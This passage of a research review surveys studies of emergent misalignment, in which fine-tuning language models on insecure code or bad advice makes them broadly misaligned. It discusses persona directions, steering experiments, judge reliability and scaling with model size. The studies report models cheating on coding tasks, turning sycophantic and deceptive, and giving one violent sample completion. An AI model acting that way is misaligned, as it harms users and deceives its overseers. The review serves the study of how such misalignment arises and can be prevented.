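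These datasets produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. A 14B-parameter model reached that rate while 99% of its answers stayed coherent, according to the summary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. The effect also appeared in models as small as 0.5B, and with a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. Such an adapter changes the matrix's output along only one direction, so broad misalignment doesn't require many separate changes to the model. This is what one would expect if later layers already turn a single direction into many kinds of bad behavior.

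Wang and colleagues extended the result to eight advice domains, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each domain, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, slightly more with the subtle errors, while fine-tuning on correct answers caused none.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training strengthens those that score well, also produced broad misalignment. A grader rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving bad advice. One score per answer contains far less information than a full written example, so training seems unlikely to have built a new character from scratch. The model's written reasoning sometimes referred to adopting a "bad boy" persona.

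### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

Wang and colleagues' explanation has three steps:

1. During pretraining, the model learns to represent many kinds of character, including malicious ones, because this helps it predict text.
2. Strengthening a malicious character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so it lowers the training loss.
3. The character is associated with bad behavior on many subjects, so the model also misbehaves outside the training domain.

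The training data don't discourage the third step, because if every example is about medicine, the loss is the same whether or not the model also gives bad financial advice.

But the model could also learn a narrow rule, "give bad answers to medical questions", and fit the data equally well. A toy model shows why training might favor the character. Let p be the strength of the malicious character and q the strength of the narrow rule, both starting at zero. The tendency to give a bad answer is

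on medical questions: z = ap + bq

on other questions: z′ = ap

Here a and b are the effects of one unit of each. The training loss depends only on z, so its gradient with respect to p is proportional to a, and with respect to q it is proportional to b. Gradient descent therefore increases p and q in the ratio a to b, and the share of the learned tendency that spreads to other questions is

z′/z = a² / (a² + b²)

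If the character has twice the effect of the narrow rule per unit (a = 2, b = 1), 80% of the tendency spreads. To reach z = 5, training moves to p = 2 and q = 1, which changes the weights by a distance of √5, or about 2.2. Using only the narrow rule would require q = 5, more than twice that distance, for the same training loss.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared broad and narrow solutions in real models. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the broad solution is much easier to reach, by measures of both efficiency and stability. In the toy model, efficiency corresponds to how much the loss falls for a given size of weight change. If the broad solution is easier to reach, that would also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no learning-rate schedule that reduced misalignment while fitting the risky financial advice equally well.

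In the toy model, a penalty on any change to answers outside medicine would hold p near zero and force training to use the narrow rule. There is evidence that a similar penalty works for a related problem, in which a behavior learned under one system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) spreads to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the model close to a reference persona while it learned the new behavior, using a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty confined behaviors to the prompt used in training. In reinforcement learning, it cut the rate at which models cheated on coding tasks from 42–55% to at most 0.2% and preserved the accuracy gains from training.

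### Finding the persona directions

Wang and colleagues looked for the malicious character inside GPT-4o by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle of the network. They selected the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data, then added each one's direction to the original model's activations to see which caused misalignment. The ten with the strongest effects included the "toxic persona" latent and several for sarcasm. The rise in the toxic persona latent's activity was enough on its own to distinguish every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

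This latent was also clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the measured misalignment rate was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. Counting only bad answers could therefore miss coupling that is already present in the activations.

There is probably more than one such character. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while steering it with a sarcasm latent did increase falsehoods. Different training datasets also led to different mixtures of bad behavior, none of which matched the effect of any single latent.

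Vetter and colleagues tested whether steering with any feature would cause misalignment. In three open models, they steered with 50 features drawn at random from those that fine-tuning had shifted most. At the best strength for each feature, the average misalignment rate was between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with between 2.2% and 4.6% for features they had chosen by meaning. The choice of feature therefore matters, but only about a fifth of the features chosen by meaning caused any misalignment. The features that caused the most misalignment were also not always good at removing it.

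### Removing and adding the persona

A feature found in a misaligned model may have caused the misalignment or only accompanied it. Nadaf (July 2026) therefore identified persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious, so the difference in activations reflected only the description. For each of four domains, including code, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference, out of 5,120 dimensions. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces.

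If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the persona subspace, one can remove it from an activation vector h by computing

h′ = h − VV<sup>T</sup>h

Nadaf did this at every step of fine-tuning on bad advice, so the later layers received no signal along these directions.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal; 27.5% when removing a random subspace |
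| Adding the subspace to the original model's activations | up to 45.4% | no misalignment when adding a random vector |
| Removing the subspace from the weight gradient | 26.6% | 26.7% without removal |

The first two results are strong evidence that the persona subspace is a cause of misalignment in this model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, also reduced misalignment with the same kind of removal in two other sizes of Qwen2.5. However, steering a 7B model away from the direction during training made its misalignment worse.

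The third intervention removed the subspace from the weight gradient, which stops training from changing the weights in ways that write directly to those directions. It may have failed because changes elsewhere can still alter the inputs to later layers, whose existing weights then activate the persona. This explanation is plausible and fits another measurement, though Nadaf did not test it. In models that others had fine-tuned on bad advice, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change. A small weight change along these directions is therefore poor evidence that the persona is inactive.

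The first result has a serious limitation, however, because removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. Its score on the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The intervention therefore did not loosen the coupling, which would require separating the side effect from the task. It may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, including a reckless medical adviser.

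When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was generating answers, misalignment fell by just 36%. The subspace seems necessary for misalignment to develop in this model, but other mechanisms may help express it afterward. All of these measurements come from a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so they don't establish that the persona came from pretraining.

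### Erosion of safety training

A simpler account is that fine-tuning erodes safety training. After pretraining, developers train chat models to be harmless, and further training on other data could undo that training, much as models forget other skills. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned models on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some, and it's hard to see why good answers would strengthen a malicious character.

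But erosion can't be the whole explanation, because models without safety training also become misaligned. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Betley and colleagues found the effect in a 32B Qwen model with no chat training. That model answered everything with code, so they put their questions inside a small web application and excluded answers that were only insecure code.

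Erosion and personas may also be two parts of one change. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a latent for the ordinary helpful assistant, which is less active in misaligned models than in controls. Increasing its activation through steering reduced the misalignment score to below 1%. Vetter and colleagues had similar results with features for safety and polite uncertainty. Fine-tuning on bad advice thus seems to weaken the helpful assistant character while strengthening a misaligned one. If so, the two accounts disagree mainly about which part matters more.

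### Format and length of the data

The spread of misalignment depends heavily on the format of the training data. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. Betley and colleagues found that format also matters at test time. Models trained on insecure code were misaligned more often when asked to answer in the form of Python code.

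Li and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with a single misalignment direction. In one 32B model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. Nadaf reports that models trained on three kinds of bad advice all moved in nearly the same direction, but all three datasets have the same advice format, so this agreement may be weaker evidence for a universal persona than it seems.

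Some behavioral evidence also counts against a simple change of character. Costa and Vicente (2026) found in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that models fine-tuned on insecure code respond quite differently from ordinary models role-playing toxic characters. A persona direction could still be one cause of the misalignment, but fine-tuning does more than reproduce the effect of an "act evil" prompt.

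Vetter and colleagues tested whether human writing about villains is enough to cause misalignment. They collected web documents that strongly activated the persona features and paired each with a suitable prompt. Fine-tuning on these pairs produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, with 32% of answers incoherent. Fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on the same documents produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers, with 5% incoherent. The chemistry answers that Zhang and colleagues used were also human-written but did cause misalignment, so the question-and-answer format may matter more than who wrote the text.

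Response length can also produce misleading results. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14B Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and make it resistant to the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again.

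Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed. Nadaf replies that the length difference came from the safe answers Rao's group had generated, so it doesn't affect the datasets in earlier studies. This reply seems right about the earlier datasets. Matching lengths removed the apparent immunity but not the original misalignment. The length difference is still a good reason to match the length of harmful and harmless answers in any control run.

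The most direct challenge may come from Nadaf's own results. On the 14B model, fine-tuning on insecure code gave between 1.8% and 5.2% misaligned answers, while fine-tuning on the same code with an educational purpose gave between 4.5% and 8.0%, so the informative control result from GPT-4o didn't reproduce. The gradients did differ in the expected direction. For 69% of 75 groups of prompts, the first training step on insecure code favored misaligned answers more than the first step on educational code did. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two shared, and a step on harmless chat pointed toward misaligned answers more closely than either. Much of what happens early in fine-tuning is therefore unrelated to whether the data are harmful.

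### Judges and thresholds

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of misalignment need stronger evidence before anyone bases deployment or regulatory decisions on them. They point to vague concepts, fragile datasets and too few causal tests. Scoring is also a problem, because the misalignment rate for the same set of answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on how the judge was configured.

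The usual threshold makes this worse. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different values on the 100-point alignment scale, so the misalignment rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. A slightly stricter judge could change the rate a lot even if the model stayed the same. Nadaf therefore relied mainly on a continuous measure, which compares the log-probabilities a model assigns to fixed misaligned and aligned answers.

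To defend the judges, Vetter and colleagues cite a study with the same setup in which the judge agreed with two human raters 91% and 93% of the time on whether an answer was misaligned. Li and colleagues found weaker agreement on a graded scale, with a correlation of 0.60 between human and model scores. Judges thus seem better at separating clearly bad answers from the rest than at measuring how bad an answer is.

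Judge error is also unlikely to explain the largest differences between harmful and control runs. In Vetter and colleagues' four models, misalignment rates were 17% to 35% after harmful fine-tuning and at most 0.4% after harmless fine-tuning in the same domain. Differences of a few percentage points are much less reliable, especially between studies.

### Predicting how far a persona spreads

Two papers from late 2026 try to predict the spread of a persona. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7B to 14B parameters under many different settings. For each run, they measured how often the model gave unsafe or sycophantic (excessively flattering) answers inside and outside the training domain. The two rates followed

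Φ<sup>−1</sup>(rate outside) ≈ α + β Φ<sup>−1</sup>(rate inside)

The function Φ<sup>−1</sup>, called the probit, converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The constants α and β differ between pairs of domains, but for a given pair, all five models fell close to the same line. For medical and do-it-yourself advice, the line explained 97% of the variance.

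Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along its line, reducing misalignment outside the domain by weakening what the model learned inside it. Training only the last three layers did more because it lowered the slope β. For medical and do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. With an invented α of −1 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical answers 98% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself answers about 60% of the time with the first slope and 40% with the second.

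The predictions are less reliable for new models. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically explained 67% of the variance for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophancy. Sycophancy also spread almost completely, regardless of which layers they trained.

Zhao and colleagues studied whether the system prompt used in training affects how widely a learned behavior spreads. They trained 120 models on four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tasks, under 15 system prompts. Behaviors spread less when the training prompt put the model further from its default assistant persona. This distance correlated with narrower spread at 0.72 for a 4B Qwen model and 0.59 for an 8B Llama model. The researchers measured the distance before fine-tuning, so it could help predict wide spread.

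### What the mechanism implies about size

If emergent misalignment works through a persona direction, making the model wider should do little to reduce it, because later layers would still use that direction in replies on many subjects.

In the toy model, the spread depends only on the ratio of a to b. A larger model, or one with more pretraining, may have a stronger and more consistent representation of malicious characters, which would raise a. It may also be better at recognizing subtle errors, and a model that can't tell bad medical advice from good is unlikely to associate the bad advice with a malicious character. Both effects would tighten the coupling.

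But a larger model may also distinguish contexts more finely, which would make the narrow rule easier to learn and raise b. If a and b grew by the same factor, the share that spreads wouldn't change. The persona account alone therefore doesn't predict more coupling in larger models, although people often read it that way.

Larger models may also learn the bad advice more thoroughly. In Mukherjee and colleagues' terms, that would move them further along the same line, while a change in coupling would shift the line or change its slope. Either could explain a higher misalignment rate in a larger model.

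## Emergent misalignment at different parameter counts

The two largest comparisons of model sizes reached different results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, by Joel Schreiber and Ariel Goldstein (May 2026), found more emergent misalignment in models with more parameters, while Domingues and colleagues (November 2026) found no clear relationship. These results may not conflict, because most of the evidence for the upward trend comes from models with 200 billion parameters or more, and Domingues and colleagues tested nothing above 70 billion.

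### Thirteen models trained on insecure code

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families, ranging from 4B to 671B parameters. They fine-tuned each model once on insecure code and once on secure code as a control, and repeated both runs with a different random seed for nearly all the open models. The open models all used a rank-32 LoRA adapter and one pass through 5,400 examples, which took 43 steps. The learning rate varied from model to model.

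Their test has 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, including deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Unlike questions, unfinished sentences also work for base models, which have had no chat training. One sentence begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

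Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the alignment of three completions of each sentence from 0 to 10. The gap in the table below is the control model's average score minus the insecure-code model's, so a positive gap means the insecure code made the model less aligned.

| Model | Parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Seeds with significant misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 | 2 |
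| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | about 200B (outside estimate) | 2.38 | not run | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 | 0 |
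| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 0.07 | missing | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly misaligned with both seeds. Across all 13 models, the correlation between parameter count and the average gap was 0.67 (p = 0.012). Schreiber and Goldstein suggest there may be a threshold, since consistent misalignment appeared only above 200B parameters. They acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o alone could account for the correlation, and that differences between model families could explain part of it.

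One way to check this is to recompute the correlation without some of the largest models. The figures below are this report's own calculations from the average gaps.

| Models included | Number of models | Correlation of size and gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 0.79 |
| All except the two DeepSeek models | 11 | 0.68 |
| 120B and below | 9 | 0.32 |
| 70B and below | 8 | 0.49 |

It is unclear why the figure for all 13 models is higher than the published 0.67. The trend remains without the DeepSeek models but is much weaker without the four models that have 200B or more parameters. With only eight or nine models left, a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

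The DeepSeek result should also be read with some caution. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on the same code datasets, with smaller batches and therefore many more steps. They left the model out of their analysis because it answered most questions with code, and their judge could score only 18 of 240 answers from the insecure-code version. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded completions that their judge classified as code, so the largest gap in their study may come from an unusual subset of answers.

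Costa and Vicente found misalignment in four other models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B). On a 100-point alignment scale, the versions trained on insecure code scored 21 to 52 points below their controls. This is decent evidence that the effect is common in very large models, though the study included no small models trained the same way for comparison.

Their results also show that a size comparison can depend heavily on the control. Insecure code lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 32.1 points from its starting level and GPT-4o's by 25.5. But secure code, the control, lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 11.0 points and slightly raised GPT-4o's. Relative to the control, GPT-4o had the larger drop, at 28.0 points compared with 21.1 for Qwen3-235B.

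Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with higher alignment scores before fine-tuning lost more after training on insecure code (r = −0.60), even after adjusting for size. But the initial score did not predict the gap between the insecure-code model and its control (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). Well-aligned models therefore seem to lose more from fine-tuning of any kind, perhaps just because their scores have more room to drop. If larger models tend to start out better aligned, researchers who don't use a control could mistake the larger drop for tighter coupling.

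### The same models on medical advice

Schreiber and Goldstein then fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice. All of them became misaligned, including the 4B model, so there is no general threshold at 200B. Model size had a correlation of 0.90 with misalignment and 0.72 with the drop on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

This appears to be the strongest evidence that coupling tightens with parameter count, but reckless medical advice is close in subject to test sentences about harm and human safety, so part of the measured effect may be the trained behavior itself. A larger model that learned the bad advice more thoroughly would score worse even if its behavior on unrelated subjects didn't change. The TruthfulQA result is less affected by this problem, and its correlation is lower. As with the code data, three of the 12 models are far larger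 than the rest, and two of those are versions of the same DeepSeek model, so these three models could strongly influence both correlations.

### Eight models up to 70B

Domingues and colleagues applied their EMERGE benchmark to eight open models from four families. All eight are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 13 datasets, including insecure code, bad advice in several fields, wrong mathematics and sycophantic answers. Every run used a rank-32 adapter, the same learning rate, one pass through the data and a single seed.

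The benchmark has 3,202 test prompts covering eight behaviors: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, dangerous content, help with weapons of mass destruction, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. Two judge models from different developers scored the answers. The table gives each model's headroom-normalized shift, averaged over behaviors and datasets.

| Model | Parameters | Released | Average shift | Change in capability (percentage points) |
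|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4B | March 2025 | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | April 2025 | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12B | March 2025 | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14B | December 2025 | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | August 2026 | 0.001 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31B | April 2026 | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | April 2025 | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70B | December 2024 | 0.306 | −1.7 |

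The rank correlation between parameter count and average shift is about −0.12 (this reference's own calculation). Leaving out either Qwen3.8-27B or Ministral-3-14B brings it to 0.00.

Two pairs of models are more informative than the full list because the models in each pair come from the same developer and generation. The average shift fell from 0.236 in Qwen3-8B to 0.197 in Qwen3-32B, and barely changed between Gemma-3-4B (0.217) and Gemma-3-12B (0.220). The raw changes, which are not adjusted for headroom, show the same pattern. Neither pair supports the idea that unrelated behaviors are more tightly coupled in larger models.

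The averages hide some differences between behaviors. In the Qwen3 pair, the shift in dangerous content was 0.172 for the 8B model and 0.088 for the 32B, but the shift in anti-human sentiment was slightly higher in the 32B. In the Gemma pair, sycophancy rose more in the larger model and hallucination more in the smaller one. Increasing size could therefore loosen the coupling to one behavior and tighten it to another.

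As expected, the control runs shifted little on average (−0.023, compared with 0.233 for the harmful runs). The one clear exception was Ministral-3-14B, which shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code. Fine-tuning also made many of its answers incoherent and lowered its capability more than any other model's. Its position at the top of the ranking may therefore partly reflect general damage.

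The models ranked similarly across datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.80. Susceptibility therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of a model, but parameter count doesn't predict it in this group. The eight behaviors also tended to rise together. After removing the average differences between datasets, Domingues and colleagues found that a single component explained 77.5% of the variation, and all eight behaviors increased along it. This fits a shared cause better than chance overlaps between features.

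### The model that did not change

Qwen3.8-27B had the strangest result in the table. Its rate of misaligned answers rose only from 0.135 to 0.137, even though its training runs converged and its adapters were active during testing. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its architecture may be responsible. Most language models use attention in every layer to combine information from different tokens, but Qwen3.8-27B uses full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers and a state-space model in the other 48.

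The LoRA adapter covered the attention weights in those 16 layers and the multilayer perceptrons (the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time) in all 64 layers, but not the state-space parts. It may have had less power to change this model than the others as a result.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Changing the perceptrons in every layer may have been enough, since rank-1 adapters on a single matrix have caused broad misalignment in other models. Alternatively, newer training methods may make models more resistant. Gemma-4-31B, the second-newest model, also had the second-lowest shift. Full fine-tuning, or an adapter that covered the state-space parts, would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone tries this, Qwen3.8-27B is poor evidence that a 27B model is less coupled than an 8B one.

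### Earlier comparisons

Betley and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is "emergent" in the usual machine-learning sense, meaning it appears in large models and cannot be predicted from small ones. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 was more misaligned than both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini showed almost no misalignment, and GPT-3.5 showed very little. The large OpenAI models were also more misaligned than the smaller open models.

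They also argue on theoretical grounds that broad misalignment would be surprising in a weak model. To become broadly misaligned, a model has to infer from the training data that whoever wrote it has bad intentions, then apply this to other situations, which they consider fairly advanced reasoning.

Both arguments have problems. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models, and they also differ in training data, methods and release date, so the comparison is of capability rather than size. The argument from reasoning works better for insecure code, where a weak model might not notice the security hole, than for obviously bad advice. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found broad misalignment in a 0.5B-parameter model trained on bad advice, and such a small model is unlikely to reason much about an author's intentions.

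Schreiber and Goldstein found a higher correlation with model size for medical advice (0.90) than for code (0.67). This suggests that recognizing the harm is not the main obstacle for small models, since size would then matter less when the harm is obvious. But the medical data misaligned every model, so the differences between them may have been easier to measure.

Several other studies have compared open models of different sizes. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found a weak trend toward more misalignment in larger models. In *Thought Crime*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen3 models on bad medical advice. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, the 32B model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time and the 8B model between 0% and 9%. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of cheating on tasks and also found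 more misalignment in the 32B model, although the effect was weak in both models.

*The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025) found the opposite trend in models from 1B to 32B parameters. Larger models tended to be less misaligned, but the correlation of −0.63 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Schreiber and Goldstein put the test's statistical power at only 49%, so it would have missed a real trend of that strength about half the time.

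### Whether the results conflict

The two large studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Between 4B and 70B parameters, the range they share, the rank correlation between size and misalignment is 0.34 for Schreiber and Goldstein's eight models and −0.12 for the eight in EMERGE (calculated for this reference). With eight models, the 95% confidence interval around −0.12 is roughly −0.8 to 0.6, so the two results are compatible with each other and with no relationship between size and misalignment.

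The studies also agree reasonably well about insecure code in smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent misalignment below 200B parameters. In EMERGE, training on insecure code gave an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, although discrimination shifted by 0.18 on the broader test.

Both studies tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It showed no misalignment when trained on Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code data, but it had the second-highest shift in EMERGE, which averages scores over 13 datasets. The choice of training data can therefore make the same model look either resistant or highly susceptible.

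The Qwen3 results are harder to reconcile. Chua and colleagues found far more misalignment at 32B than at 8B, while Domingues and colleagues found slightly less. Both studies used the same two models, so model family and release date can't explain the difference. But Chua and colleagues studied them as reasoning models, while Domingues and colleagues turned reasoning off. Chua's figures are also for a single kind of data, and the EMERGE average could hide a large difference on medical advice. It's unclear which of these differences matters most.

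The results suggest that parameter count has little consistent effect below about 70B. Misalignment from insecure code seems stronger above 200B, but the evidence comes from a handful of models that differ from the smaller ones in more than size.

### Early stopping

Overtraining is probably the most important of these other differences. If larger models learn the task sooner, the same number of steps gives them more training after they have learned it. Schreiber and Goldstein tested the models at regular checkpoints to see when the misalignment appeared. For each run that ended in significant misalignment, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the gap between the insecure-code model and its control was not statistically significant. They also measured how much of the task the model had learned by then, as a percentage of its final level.

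| Model and seed | Last checkpoint without a significant gap (of 40 steps) | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second | 32 | 100.0% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before any significant misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the task performance. This is quite good evidence that learning to write insecure code and becoming broadly misaligned are partly separate processes. In the insecure-code run described earlier, a 32B Qwen model likewise diverged from its control on the coding task before it diverged on misalignment.

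The table gives some support to the idea that larger models learn faster. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8, while Llama-3.1-70B had learned only 87% by step 28. DeepSeek then had 32 more steps to become misaligned, while Llama had 12. Qwen3-30B-Base trained for only eight steps after its last checkpoint without a significant gap, and its gap reached 1.00 in that time. With more training, the model might have become considerably more misaligned.

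Small models might not become as misaligned as large ones even if they trained for longer. When Betley and colleagues continued training on insecure code beyond one pass through the data, the probability of misaligned answers plateaued.

In the early-stopping results, a gap that is not statistically significant can still be real, especially with only 720 completions per model. Also, because each model's own final performance counts as 100%, two models at 93% may differ in how often they write insecure code. A fair comparison of sizes would match the models on that absolute rate.

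Early stopping was also much less effective for medical advice. Significant misalignment appeared, on average, after 38.6% of the improvement in training loss, and no model reached 90% without it. This would be expected if the medical test partly measures the trained behavior. Coupling between more closely related behaviors may also be harder to avoid.

The code-trained models give some support to this second explanation. Truthfulness is arguably closer to writing deceptive code than most of the other tested behaviors are. TruthfulQA scores dropped significantly in 13 runs, including some with 8B Llama models, while only seven runs showed broad misalignment. TruthfulQA scores also correlated more strongly with task learning, at 0.62 on average compared with 0.07 for the broader test. Small models can therefore have side effects that a test of general misalignment misses.

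Early stopping avoided the TruthfulQA drop in 11 of the 13 runs, with an average of 99% of the task learned. In the other two runs, the drop came almost at once, after DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned only 5.9% of the task and before Llama-3.1-70B had made any measurable progress. Both models are large, but early stopping worked in the other Llama-3.1-70B run, so the early drop seems to depend on chance as well as size.

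Stopping training early may also hide misalignment in some models. Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B system prompts designed to bring out bad behavior. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek model gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to its secure-code control (36%) than to the fully trained version (74%). Under several such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen model gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, much closer to the fully trained version (52–53%) than to the control (21–27%). At least in Qwen3-235B, misalignment seems to have been present before the ordinary test could detect it.

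Rao and colleagues tracked the direction of the LoRA update and the size of the gradients during training, but neither reliably indicated when a model's behavior would change. To compare models of different sizes at the same stage of misalignment, researchers therefore still have to test the models' behavior at many checkpoints.

### The effect of the learning rate

OpenAI's fine-tuning service gives no access to intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not apply early stopping to GPT-4o. They lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The gap between the insecure-code model and its control fell from 2.38 to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-code task.

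If the task performance at the default rate counts as 1, the ratio of side effect to task learned was 2.38 at that rate. At the lower rate it was

0.56 / 0.977 ≈ 0.57

The ratio therefore fell by a factor of about four with no change in model size. The average gap for DeepSeek-V3.1 was only about 3.4 times the gap for Qwen3-235B, so learning rate alone could in principle produce a difference that large.

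The exact reduction is uncertain. Schreiber and Goldstein's detailed results give GPT-4o alignment scores of 90.4% after secure code and 77.0% after insecure code, which would be a gap of 1.34 on the ten-point scale. If that starting figure is right, the gap fell by 58% rather than 76%, which is still a large effect for a single change in settings.

The result does not necessarily conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that no learning-rate schedule gave less misalignment at the same training loss, because task performance and training loss measure different things. A model that already writes insecure code in nearly every answer can still lower its loss by becoming more confident in the exact wording of the examples. The GPT-4o model with the low learning rate may have stopped at a higher loss, but Schreiber and Goldstein could not check this through OpenAI's service.

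Two models with equal task scores could be at quite different points in training. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment in most of their runs rose roughly with the logarithm of the fall in training loss, so even small differences in loss could matter once a model has learned the task. Comparisons across model sizes should therefore report training loss as well as task performance.

Neither of the large studies isolates the effect of parameter count from that of learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein chose a rate for each model using rules of thumb, so learning rate and size may vary together. Domingues and colleagues used 0.00001 for every model, which avoids that problem but may train some sizes more effectively than others. Testing several learning rates at each size would be a better design.

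### Counting parameters and comparing families

Researchers could disagree about how to measure the size of the largest open models. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein counted all the parameters, reasoning that fine-tuning may affect any of them. But Qwen3-235B uses only about 22B parameters per token and DeepSeek-V3.1 about 37B, so counting only those would make both smaller than a dense 70B Llama model.

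The relationship between size and misalignment depends heavily on whether size is measured in total or active parameters. Across the 12 open models, misalignment from insecure code has a correlation of 0.83 with total parameters but only 0.42 with active parameters (this reference's own calculations, using the developers' figures). Domingues and colleagues avoided the issue by testing only dense models, which is one reason their study stops at 70B. It is unclear which count is more relevant to coupling. Total parameters are a better guide to how much a model can store, while active parameters are closer to the amount of computation behind each answer.

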